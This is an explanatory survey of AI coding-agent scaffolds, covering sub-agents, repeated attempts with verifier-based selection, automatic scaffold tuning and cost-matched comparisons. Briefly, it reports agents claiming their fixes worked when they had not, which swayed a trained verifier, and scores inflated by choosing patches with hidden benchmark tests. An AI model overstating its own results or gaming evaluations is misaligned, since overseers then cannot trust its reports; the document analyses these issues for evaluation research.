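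The main reason to split a task into separate runs is that each run leaves a shorter record for the model to reread. If the model rereads all earlier steps at every step, a 40-step run requires 0 + 1 + … + 39 = 780 step rereads. Two separate 20-step runs require 190 each, or 380 in total. If the model also has to reread one result from the first run at every step of the second, the total rises to only about 400.

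Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Use Subagents* that this saving depends on finding a good place to divide the work. They represent a run as a graph in which lines connect each step to the later steps that depend on it. A good place to divide the work is a line whose removal would split the graph in two, because only one piece of information then has to pass between the two parts. In the username task, finding every validator could be a separate job, since the main agent needs only the list of locations. Editing and testing are harder to separate, because each step depends on many earlier ones.

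They compared a single agent with four ways of using sub-agents, all built on Codex. These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo (writing whole repositories) | Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77.1 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 62.3 |
| TDAG | 73.1 | 51.2 | 54.2 | 66.6 |
| DynTaskMAS | 71.9 | 52.3 | 54.1 | 67.2 |
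| Graph-of-Agents | 69.1 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 62.8 |
| SAIGE | 75.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 74.4 |

Three existing general methods, TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents, scored below the single agent on both coding benchmarks, and did so again with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They scored lower in all 12 comparisons, though some of the gaps were small. On Terminal-Bench they also used more tokens than the single agent, so the theoretical saving did not appear. Sub-agents usually helped on research reports and everyday tasks, where the parts are easier to separate. SAIGE, the team's own method, starts a sub-agent only where it predicts that the work will divide cleanly. It gained 12 points on everyday tasks but did not clearly beat the single agent on coding.

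Current models seem unlikely to delegate unless told to. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) asked agents to make an AI model's server earn as much as possible per hour of processor time. When sub-agents were optional, neither agent tested started one. When the researchers required at least five delegated tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's result in Codex fell from $9.70 to $2.09 per hour, and the cost of running the agent rose from $43 to $70. In that run, the main agent followed a sub-agent's advice that one major rewrite was too risky.

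## What do repeated attempts and selection add?

A scaffold can also run the same task several times from scratch and submit only one result. On SWE-bench Verified, this has raised scores by about 5 to 17 points. The gain depends on how often at least one attempt is correct and whether the scaffold can select a correct one.

### Fresh attempts and retries within a run

A fresh attempt starts with a clean copy of the code and no record of earlier attempts, so a model that misread the bug report once may read it correctly the next time. A retry within a run keeps the edited files and the record of what went wrong. The model can use a failed test to correct its work, but it may also keep working from a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

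An agent that runs a test, sees it fail and corrects its patch is still making a single attempt, whereas a scaffold may make ten fresh attempts and submit one of the patches. Because both methods end in a single submission, leaderboards can list their scores together without showing how many attempts each made. Agentless's scores in 2024, for example, came from choosing among 40 patches.

Some designs, such as tree search, fall in between. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a verifier that ranks possible actions within one run before the agent takes any of them. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses parts of earlier attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved more tasks than independent attempts did, at up to 17.4% lower cost.

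### Pass@1, coverage and the selected score

Suppose a model makes ten fresh attempts at the Django username bug. Three patches fix both validators, five fix only the ASCII one, and two break something else. The model's pass@1 on this task is 30%, and its coverage with ten attempts is 100%. The selected score, which papers often call best@k, depends on which patch the scaffold submits. It cannot exceed coverage, and it can fall below pass@1 if the scaffold often selects a wrong patch when a correct one is available.

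Researchers often make n attempts per task and then estimate coverage for some smaller number, k. If c of the n attempts are right, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no right one. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

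*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that calculating the chance of at least one success in five attempts directly from a measured success rate gives estimates that are too low on average. For a measured rate of 30%, this calculation is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. The measured rate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and those errors do not cancel out once the formula raises the failure rate to the fifth power.

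Coverage also has to be calculated for each task before averaging. If a model with a pass@1 of 50% had an even chance on every task, five attempts would cover 97% of them. If it always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, its coverage would stay at 50% however many attempts it made.

### 250 attempts at each bug

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt, rises when a model gets hundreds or thousands of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, they ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 times per task in Moatless Tools, a scaffold for finding and editing code. Coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score on Lite at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

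They found that coverage often follows a curve of the form

coverage ≈ exp(a·kᵇ)

where k is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. A curve drawn through the two published endpoints for SWE-bench Lite has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. On that curve, each doubling of the number of attempts adds about five points. Going from one attempt to two costs one extra attempt per task, while going from 125 to 250 costs 125 extra attempts for about the same gain.

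The 56% is not comparable with the 43%, because Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to identify the correct patches. A programmer with a new bug does not have those tests, which developers usually write along with the repair. A scaffold that used them to choose among its patches would submit a correct one whenever it had one, so its score would equal its coverage. Rerunning only the failed tasks has the same flaw. So does keeping the better of two benchmark results, which Schema's developers did on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

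In the same study, five attempts per task with DeepSeek's model covered 29.6% of Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. To reach 29.6% in practice, a scaffold would need to pick the right patch out of five without the hidden tests.

Many attempts also magnify faults in the grading. If a wrong patch has a 1% chance of passing weak tests, the chance that at least one of 250 wrong patches passes is 92%. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the Lite tasks had test suites that could pass a patch on one run and fail it on another. Their results were similar without those tasks, but that check would not catch tests that consistently pass wrong patches.

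On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, coverage (the share of problems with at least one right answer) for the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Three methods were used to select an answer without an answer key, and the most any of them improved over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Two relied on voting, which cannot find a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts. The third used a trained scoring model, which also failed to find many of the rare right answers.

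### How a scaffold chooses

The ten patches for the username bug show how the main methods work.

With a majority vote, the scaffold groups patches that make the same change and submits one from the largest group. If the five incomplete fixes here all match, and the three complete ones do too, the incomplete fix wins five to three and the scaffold submits the wrong patch. Voting works only when the model produces the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

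The scaffold can also apply each patch to a clean copy of the code and run the repository's existing tests. This is fair, because a programmer would have those tests too. The tests would probably eliminate the two patches that break something else. The other eight would tie, because no existing test covers the bug.

A model can write new tests from the bug report to separate those eight patches. Only the three complete fixes would pass a test that submits a username ending in a line break to both validators. A test that tries only the ASCII validator would leave all eight tied, and a mistaken test could reject the correct patches.

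A trained verifier is a model that has learned to recognise successful runs. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built one from an open-weight Qwen model. They gave it 1,318 successful runs and 1,318 failed ones from a separate set of tasks, and trained it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the agent had solved the problem. To score a new run, the verifier reads the bug report, the trajectory and the patch. The score is

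P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The scaffold submits the patch from the run with the highest score.

A general-purpose model can act as judge without this training. In *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1*, the coding-tool company Augment Code describes using OpenAI's o1 to combine attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company did not take the idea further because it considered the extra cost unrealistic for everyday use.

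Judges can also struggle to separate good runs from bad ones. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines scores that GPT-5.6 Luna gave to 180 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, five on each of 36 tasks. Every task had both successful and failed runs. The scores were often nearly tied, with a median gap of 0.049 and a gap below 0.02 on 14 tasks. With gaps this narrow, small scoring errors can change which run the scaffold submits.

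### How much selection recovers

Three projects from 2024 and 2025 measured the selected score and coverage on SWE-bench Verified, so their results show how much of the available gain their methods captured. Pan and colleagues used the verifier described above. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained verifier with generated tests and then combined them. CodeMonkeys, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, used tests and then a further selection run.

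| Project and selection method | Attempts per task | Pass@1 | Selected score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, trained verifier | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% |
| R2E-Gym, trained verifier | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| R2E-Gym, tests | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| R2E-Gym, both | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| CodeMonkeys, tests and selection run | 10 | | 57.4% | 69.8% |

SWE-Gym's verifier captured about half of the gain that perfect selection would have given. In R2E-Gym, each selection method alone captured around 30%, and combining them captured 55%.

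Jain and colleagues examined why each method fell short. Their tests came from a second agent they had trained to explore the repository and write a script of ten tests. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one. Many either passed the original faulty code or failed the correct repair. A few made selection worse by passing incorrect patches and failing correct ones.

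The trained verifier scores each run separately, so ties are rare, but its scores depended heavily on what the agent said about its own work. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that saw only the patch, the score after selection fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failed run that the verifier rated correct, it gave the most weight to passages where the agent said that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases. An agent that repaired only the ASCII validator could make similar claims.

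The combined method first keeps only the patches that the verifier rates highest. It then drops those that do worst on the existing tests and ranks the rest by how many generated tests they pass, using the verifier's score to break ties. The early cut removes some patches that a harmful test might have favoured. Skipping that cut lowered the benchmark score from 51.0% to 49.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. Using only the existing tests, without the generated ones, lowered it to 47.4%.

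Improving selection can be cheaper than making more attempts. In R2E-Gym, going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the score after selection from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 attempts and generating five more sets of tests instead raised it to 49.3%, and writing tests usually costs much less than another attempt at the repair.

CodeMonkeys combined retries with fresh attempts. It made ten attempts per task. In each attempt, the model wrote a patch and a test script, and could revise each up to eight times after running them. CodeMonkeys then ran every patch against all the tests and sent the three patches that passed the most to a final run, in which the model could test them further before choosing one. The whole benchmark cost about $2,292, or $4.58 per task. Writing the patches accounted for 60% of this, writing the tests for 19%, and the final selection for 6%.

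Selection takes more compute if a verifier has to read every run in full. *LatentSift* (2026) tries to reduce this by filtering the runs first.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later results

Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise from 62.3% to about 70% on SWE-bench Verified came from making several attempts and choosing among them, rather than from a better scaffold. Anthropic reported the higher score as 70.3% in February 2025, although some later tables give 70.2%.

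The method, described in the appendix to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, makes several attempts in parallel and discards patches that break the repository's visible tests. A scoring model ranks the remaining patches, and the scaffold submits the best one without using hidden tests to choose it. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes the same approach on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the scoring model kept improving results beyond what majority voting could reach.

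The eight-point gain is slightly overstated because the two scores cover different sets of tasks. The 70.3% is for the 489 tasks that Anthropic could run. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* reports that an ordinary attempt scored 63.7% on those same tasks, so the gain was 6.6 points. The 62.3% and 63.7% scores appear to come from the same results, because 62.3% of 500 and 63.7% of 489 are both about 311 solved tasks. The 62.3% seems to count the other 11 tasks as failures.

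Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained less. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, a page from a company that sells a coding agent, lists Anthropic's scores as 77.2% for one attempt and 82.0% with parallel attempts. In Verdent's own scaffold, the same model scored 76.1% with one attempt and 81.2% with three. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's 82.0% is a selected score, with one answer chosen per task, while Verdent's 81.2% is coverage, the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt.

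*SWE-World* (2026) reports the largest recent gain from a small number of attempts. Its verifier is a model that predicts test results without running any code. Choosing among eight attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent model, the verifier raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two older trained verifiers, one of them from R2E-Gym, reached only 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts, so the newer verifier's lead of almost nine points came entirely from how it chose.

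That result may depend partly on information that a scaffold would not normally have. *SWE-Master* (2026), which uses the same verifier, describes its input as the patch, the modified files and the test cases relevant to the evaluation. If these include the benchmark's hidden tests, the verifier can read the tests whose results it is predicting. The 68.2% would then overstate how well the method would do on a new bug, and the comparison would be unfair to the older verifiers, which read only the run and its patch.

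### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

If the verifier makes mistakes, a weak model often can't match a strong one, however many attempts it gets.

Suppose a scaffold makes fresh attempts until its verifier accepts one. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and f the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt. If the verifier accepts every right attempt, the share of accepted answers that are right is

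p / (p + f(1 − p))

If a verifier accepts every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones, and single attempts succeed 30% of the time, then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or 81%, of accepted attempts are correct. If single attempts succeed only 5% of the time, that share drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%, because the weaker model produces many more wrong attempts for each right one.

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so allowing more attempts cannot raise either figure. In the second case, the verifier accepts an attempt after about seven tries on average, and the accepted attempt is wrong about two times in three. That model would reach 81% only if the verifier accepted no more than 1.2% of wrong attempts.

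Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) on two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. One exercise was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

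Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those written by weaker models failed the larger set more often than those written by stronger models. For several weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's score with a single attempt, so they could not have caught up with GPT-4o however many attempts they were given.

Extra attempts can even make accepted answers less likely to be right when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B. In their example, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. If it accepts the first attempt, the answer is right 84% of the time. If it rejects the first attempt, the task is probably hard, and an accepted second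 attempt is right only 58% of the time. An accepted third attempt is right 42% of the time.

Whether the scaffold should keep trying therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the scaffold in this example should stop after two attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm at four times the benefit in their HumanEval experiments, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. Benchmarks usually score a wrong answer the same as no answer, so their scores don't reflect this harm.

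The argument applies only to a verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt separately, whereas most of the coding scaffolds above compare attempts and pick the best. A verifier that accepts some wrong patches can still rank a right one higher. The ceiling disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with software that checks formal mathematical proofs. The experiments used short functions with tests written by people, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about agents that repair whole repositories and write their own tests.

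Results on real repositories show a similar levelling off. In R2E-Gym, the score after selection stopped rising at around 43% with either method alone, even though further attempts kept producing correct patches. Using both methods raised that limit by about seven points, because each caught some of the other's mistakes. Even then, the scaffold had a correct patch for another 13.4% of tasks but submitted a wrong one.

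## How much can tuning a scaffold raise the score, and when does it stop?

A developer can tune a scaffold by running a benchmark, changing the scaffold in response to the failures, and repeating the process with the same model. Researchers use the term elicitation for the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Plotting the score after each round shows how much additional effort improves it. In published cases on Terminal-Bench, tuning added between about 2 and 19 points, with the largest gains coming from minimal starting scaffolds. When researchers tried a tuned scaffold on new coding or terminal tasks, most of the gain disappeared.

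### Tuning by hand

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, tuned its coding agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 while keeping the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that the score rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, a gain of about 12 of the 89 tasks. After each run, several agents searched the trajectories for errors, another agent combined their findings, and the team changed the scaffold. In the most common failure, the model wrote a solution, reread it, decided it looked right and stopped without testing it.

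The team made seven changes:

- The prompt told the model to plan, build, test and fix, and to compare its results with the task rather than with its own code.
- When the model tried to finish, the scaffold reminded it to check its work against the task.
- At the start of each run, the scaffold gave the model a map of the directories and a list of installed tools.
- The prompt warned that automatic tests would grade the work, so details such as file paths had to match exactly.
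- The scaffold warned the model about the time limit.
- After many edits to one file, the scaffold suggested a different approach. Some earlier runs had tried small variations on a failing idea more than ten times.
- The model reasoned more during planning and final checks than during the work in between.

Only the last change has separate scores. The agent scored 53.9% when it used the highest reasoning setting throughout, because many runs ran out of time. It scored 63.6% at the next setting down and 66.5% with the mixture. The final 2.9 points amount to fewer than three tasks and could be chance. The 9.7-point difference between the two uniform settings equals about 70% of the whole improvement. Trivedy does not give the reasoning setting behind the original 52.8%. If it was the highest one, most of the gain may have come from less reasoning, and the other six changes may have added little.

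### The automatic loop

At LangChain, people helped to choose the changes. In automatic tuning, an agent edits the scaffold and a program decides whether to keep each edit. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built a loop of this kind, known as AHE. One of its edits shows the steps:

1. Run the tasks. In one task, the agent had to write a program that renders an image. In both attempts it produced the correct image, then deleted it while tidying up, and failed.
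2. Gather the failures. A second agent reads the trajectories, works out why each run failed and looks for patterns across tasks.
3. Propose an edit. A third agent changes the scaffold's files and records which tasks the change should fix and which it might break. Here it added a rule against resetting anything after a successful final check, and it changed the shell tool to block commands that would delete the checked files.
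4. Test the edit. In the next round, the agent again tried to delete the image, the shell tool refused, and both attempts passed.
5. Keep or reject it. The loop compares the results with the predictions and reverses edits that did not work.

The editing agent could not change the model, its reasoning setting or the tests, so it could not raise the score by those routes.

AHE started from a bash-only scaffold and used GPT-5.4 for all three agents. Ten rounds, with two attempts per task in each, took about 32 hours. The score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for the same model in Codex.

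The loop set new best scores in rounds 2, 5, 6 and 8, but the score fell from 75.8% in round 6 to 73.0% in round 7, and rounds 9 and 10 brought no further improvement. The score dipped partly because the editing agent foresaw only about one in nine of the tasks that its edits broke. It had more success predicting fixes, about a third of which came true, roughly five times the rate for random guesses.

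Lin and colleagues also added each part of the final scaffold to the original one separately. A memory file with 12 lessons raised the score to 75.3%, the new tools raised it to 73.0%, and a set of automatic checks raised it to 71.9%. The longer system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts prompt the model to recheck its work, so combining them wastes steps. This is a plausible reason for gains to level off, although with 89 tasks, chance could explain much of the difference.

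### Weak and strong starting points

A minimal scaffold leaves more room for improvement. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with a short prompt and basic file and shell tools, then had each model propose edits to its own scaffold. It used 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 180 from AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated apps.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
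|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

Qwen had the lowest starting score on all three benchmarks and gained the most on two. The final scaffolds contained few changes. On Terminal-Bench, MiniMax's had three: create the required output file early, use the correct format for structured content, and change approach after 50 tool messages. Qwen's had four, including a check for missing software and a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged. On AppWorld, the edits in the final scaffolds mostly concerned retrieving all the relevant data from an app and marking tasks as complete correctly. GLM-5 gained 40.6 points there, which suggests the original scaffold left out something basic about how the apps work.

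An earlier project began from a similarly low base. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave a coding agent a command line and a simple file editor, then had it rewrite its own code for 80 rounds. The program first tries each new version on ten tasks and tests the more promising ones further. It archives every version that can still edit code, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later. When choosing which version to modify next, it favours those with high scores and those with few descendants. Two simpler programs, one without the archive and one in which the original agent made all the changes, did worse.

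Eighty rounds of automatic tuning raised a weak scaffold's score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most hand-built scaffolds also scored around 50% with that model. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, tuning raised the score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* has had several successors. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates a version of an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent improves its own tools while it works on a task.

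Scores follow a very different curve when tuning starts from a strong scaffold. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) began with Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, an improved version of it. The editing agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, could read the code, scores and trajectories of every earlier attempt, and it opened 82 files in a typical round. A search takes a few hours.

In a ten-round search on Terminal-Bench 2, each of the first six rounds scored below the starting 64.4%. The first two lost 5.6 and 6.7 points. Both combined a bug fix with a new prompt that told the model to clean up, and the editing agent concluded that this prompt made the model delete files it still needed. In round 7, the agent left the existing code alone and added a summary of the working directory, installed languages and available memory to the first prompt. This change, similar to LangChain's directory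 map, gave the best result up to that point.

The final scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA on the public leaderboard. The difference is one or two tasks, too small to distinguish from chance. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the final scaffold scored 37.6% and Terminus-KIRA scored 33.7%.

### Does the gain carry over to new tasks?

Most of these scores come from the same tasks that the teams used for tuning. A rule such as "do not delete the finished image" could help with many jobs, but an editor that works from the same 89 tasks every round can also add rules that help only with those tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that Terminal-Bench is too small and expensive to split into tuning tasks and test tasks. Instead, they searched the final code for details of specific tasks. This would catch a copied file name, but probably not a general rule that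 happens to suit the benchmark.

Self-Harness divided its tasks into two groups, and the model that proposed edits never saw the trajectories from the second. However, the program accepted an edit only if neither group's score fell and at least one rose, so the second group's results helped decide which edits were kept. An edit that did well there by chance was more likely to be accepted, which inflates the final score. Some of the gains were also tiny. GLM-5 went from 48.5% to 50.0% on the second group of SWE-bench tasks, which is one extra success in 66 attempts.

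Lin and colleagues ran a cleaner test by running AHE's finished scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 75.6% of the tasks, compared with 75.2% for the original scaffold, a difference of two tasks in 500. It also used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench, switching to the tuned scaffold raised the scores of other models too, by 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6.3 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These gains suggest that the edits were not specific to GPT-5.4, but they were measured on the same tasks used to tune the scaffold.

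*Meta-Harness* has better evidence of transfer outside agentic work. Lee and colleagues tuned programs that choose which solved examples to show a model. On nine new text-classification datasets, their program averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed alternative. On 200 new olympiad-level maths problems, another program raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the tuning. It beat an ordinary keyword search for examples by only 1.3 points.

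The most direct test of AHE on unseen terminal tasks found no average gain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 for the final test. On those 34, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. The average was 63.2% before and after tuning. A test this small could miss a real gain of a few points, but it would probably have shown some sign of a general improvement as large as AHE's original 7.3 points.

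Wang and colleagues allowed the loop five rounds, compared with ten for Lin and colleagues, and removed an agent that searched the web for advice at the start. That agent was instructed to look up the top entries on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard and how they worked, so some of AHE's original gain may have come from published advice about the benchmark.

Repairs to the benchmark may also affect scores. Using GPT-5.4 with the bash-only starting scaffold, Lin and colleagues got 69.7% on version 2, while Wang and colleagues got between 75% and 76% on the repaired version 2.1. The two teams' settings differed in other ways, but the gap is nearly as large as the gain from ten rounds of tuning. When Wang and colleagues tuned and tested on the same repaired tasks, GPT-5.4 gained only 2.7 points.

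### Where the curves flatten

Researchers often plot the best score so far, which can never fall. This curve rises and then flattens even if the edits to the scaffold have no effect. Suppose every version of the scaffold is equally good, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible for two attempts at each of 89 tasks. On average, the best of two scores will be 1.1 points above the true value, the best of five 2.3 points above, and the best of ten 3.1 points above. Going from ten scores to twenty adds only another 0.7 points.

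AHE's reported 77.0% matches its score from round 8, the loop's peak, so it includes whatever luck that round had. That luck could account for some of the 7.3-point gain, but probably less than half. Rerunning the chosen scaffold would give a fairer score, and running it on new tasks would be better still.

Even a real plateau may reflect the limits of the tuning method rather than of the model. With AHE's memory file alone, the agent succeeded in 63.3% of attempts at hard tasks, compared with 53.3% with the complete scaffold. The loop optimised the overall score, and 55 of the 89 tasks were of medium difficulty, so it could favour edits that helped those at the expense of the 30 hard ones. ForgeCode, a hand-built scaffold, also has a leaderboard score of 81.8% with Opus 4.6, 5.4 points above the result in *Meta-Harness*, although Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from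 the public code.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why tuning did so little on Terminal-Bench. A shell and a short prompt are already enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve, and many of the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning. They therefore tried tuning on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where the agent must work out unfamiliar rules. The agent could rewrite its memory, tools and instructions as it played, within a budget of 2,000 actions.

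With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score rose from 43.3% with a fixed scaffold to 59.3% when the agent could revise only its memory, and to 77.5% when it could revise everything. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1%, 25.9% and 38.2%. Some of the most useful additions were small programs, such as one that compares successive frames of a game. The agent is meant to fit its scaffold closely to a single game. The result therefore shows that tuning can still add a lot when there is much to learn about a task, but it is not evidence that a scaffold tuned on one game will do better on the next.

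Gains were smaller on five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, where the starting scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex. Over 12 hours, revising the scaffold raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

### Thirty-five releases of one agent

Companies also change their scaffolds constantly during ordinary product development, usually without testing each change on a benchmark. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affected Qwen Code, Alibaba's agent software for its Qwen models. They connected each of 35 successive releases, from version 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, to the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B on their own server. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

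The share of tasks solved did not rise significantly across the 35 releases, and some early releases did better than later ones. Tokens and tool calls per task nearly doubled. Fifty tasks are too few to compare consecutive releases, but a steady climb of more than about five points over the whole series would probably have been visible. The ten-minute limit on each task may have hidden some improvement, because releases that make more calls are more likely to run out of time.

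The developers may have improved the product for its users even when the score stayed flat, because a bug-fixing benchmark does not measure better security or support for extensions. Releases with more new features tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.44, but they also used more tokens. Releases that were mostly bug fixes used more tokens without solving more tasks.

Drops in quality most often followed changes to context management or to the code that connects the scaffold to the model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced several drops to individual changes, all of which had passed the project's automatic checks. Those checks tested whether the software ran correctly but didn't measure how well the agent did its job.

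## Is a scaffold's gain only more computation?

A scaffold that plans, checks its work and tries again also makes more model calls, so its higher score may come from the extra computation rather than from its design. To find out, a researcher has to give the simpler scaffold the same amount of computation. On short programming exercises in 2024, plain retries did as well as elaborate agents and cost less. In tests from 2026, popular coding scaffolds usually solved about the same number of tasks with the same model, even when one cost several times as much as another. In a few cases the better scaffold was also cheaper, so extra computation cannot explain its higher score.

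### Comparing scaffolds at equal cost

Suppose scaffold A writes a plan, reviews its patch and revises it. It solves 60 of 100 tasks at $2.00 each. Scaffold B runs a plain loop and solves 50 at $1.00 each, so A looks ten points better.

Now suppose B makes a second attempt whenever a check rejects its first. Say B always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves another 20, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 60. Its first attempts solve 20 + 30 = 50 tasks. If the check catches every failure, B retries the 50 tasks it missed. Thirty of those are even-chance tasks, so the retries solve 15 more. B now solves 65 tasks at an average cost of $1.50, which beats A on both score and cost.

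This depends on the check. If the check caught half of the failures, the retries would add 7.5 tasks and B would still trail A, at 57.5. To overtake A, B needs a check that catches more than two-thirds of its failures, assuming the check never rejects a correct patch.

A might also improve with a second attempt, so comparing scaffolds at one budget isn't enough. A better test runs each scaffold at several budgets and plots score against cost. The options worth considering lie on the Pareto frontier, where no alternative scores higher without costing more. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues point out in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that a random mixture of two agents also counts as an alternative. Sending half of the tasks to B with retries and half to B without them would solve 57.5% for $1.25 per task. A new scaffold that solved 55% for $1.25 would therefore fall below the frontier.

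Comparisons across reasoning settings need the same care, because a higher setting can also raise both score and cost. On *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of designing software specifications, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.447 out of 1 at its maximum setting and 0.274 at the "high" setting, which cost about a tenth as much.

### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Kapoor and colleagues tested three agents with high published scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. Each agent runs the model's program on the exercise's example tests. If a test fails, LDB debugs the program, Reflexion retries with written notes, and LATS uses tree search.

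They compared these agents with three much simpler methods. "Retry" calls the model again, up to five times, until a program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, so later attempts differ more from earlier ones. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Over five runs of each method, warming and the best of the elaborate agents did not differ significantly in accuracy. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Escalation was more accurate than LDB with GPT-3.5, at less than half the cost. On this benchmark, retrying was enough to explain the agents' high scores, and debugging, reflection and search had no clear additional effect.

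HumanEval is unusually well suited to retries because every exercise comes with tests that can reject a wrong program, while a bug report such as the one about Django usernames comes without them. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether the more elaborate techniques would help on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

### Three scaffolds and seven models

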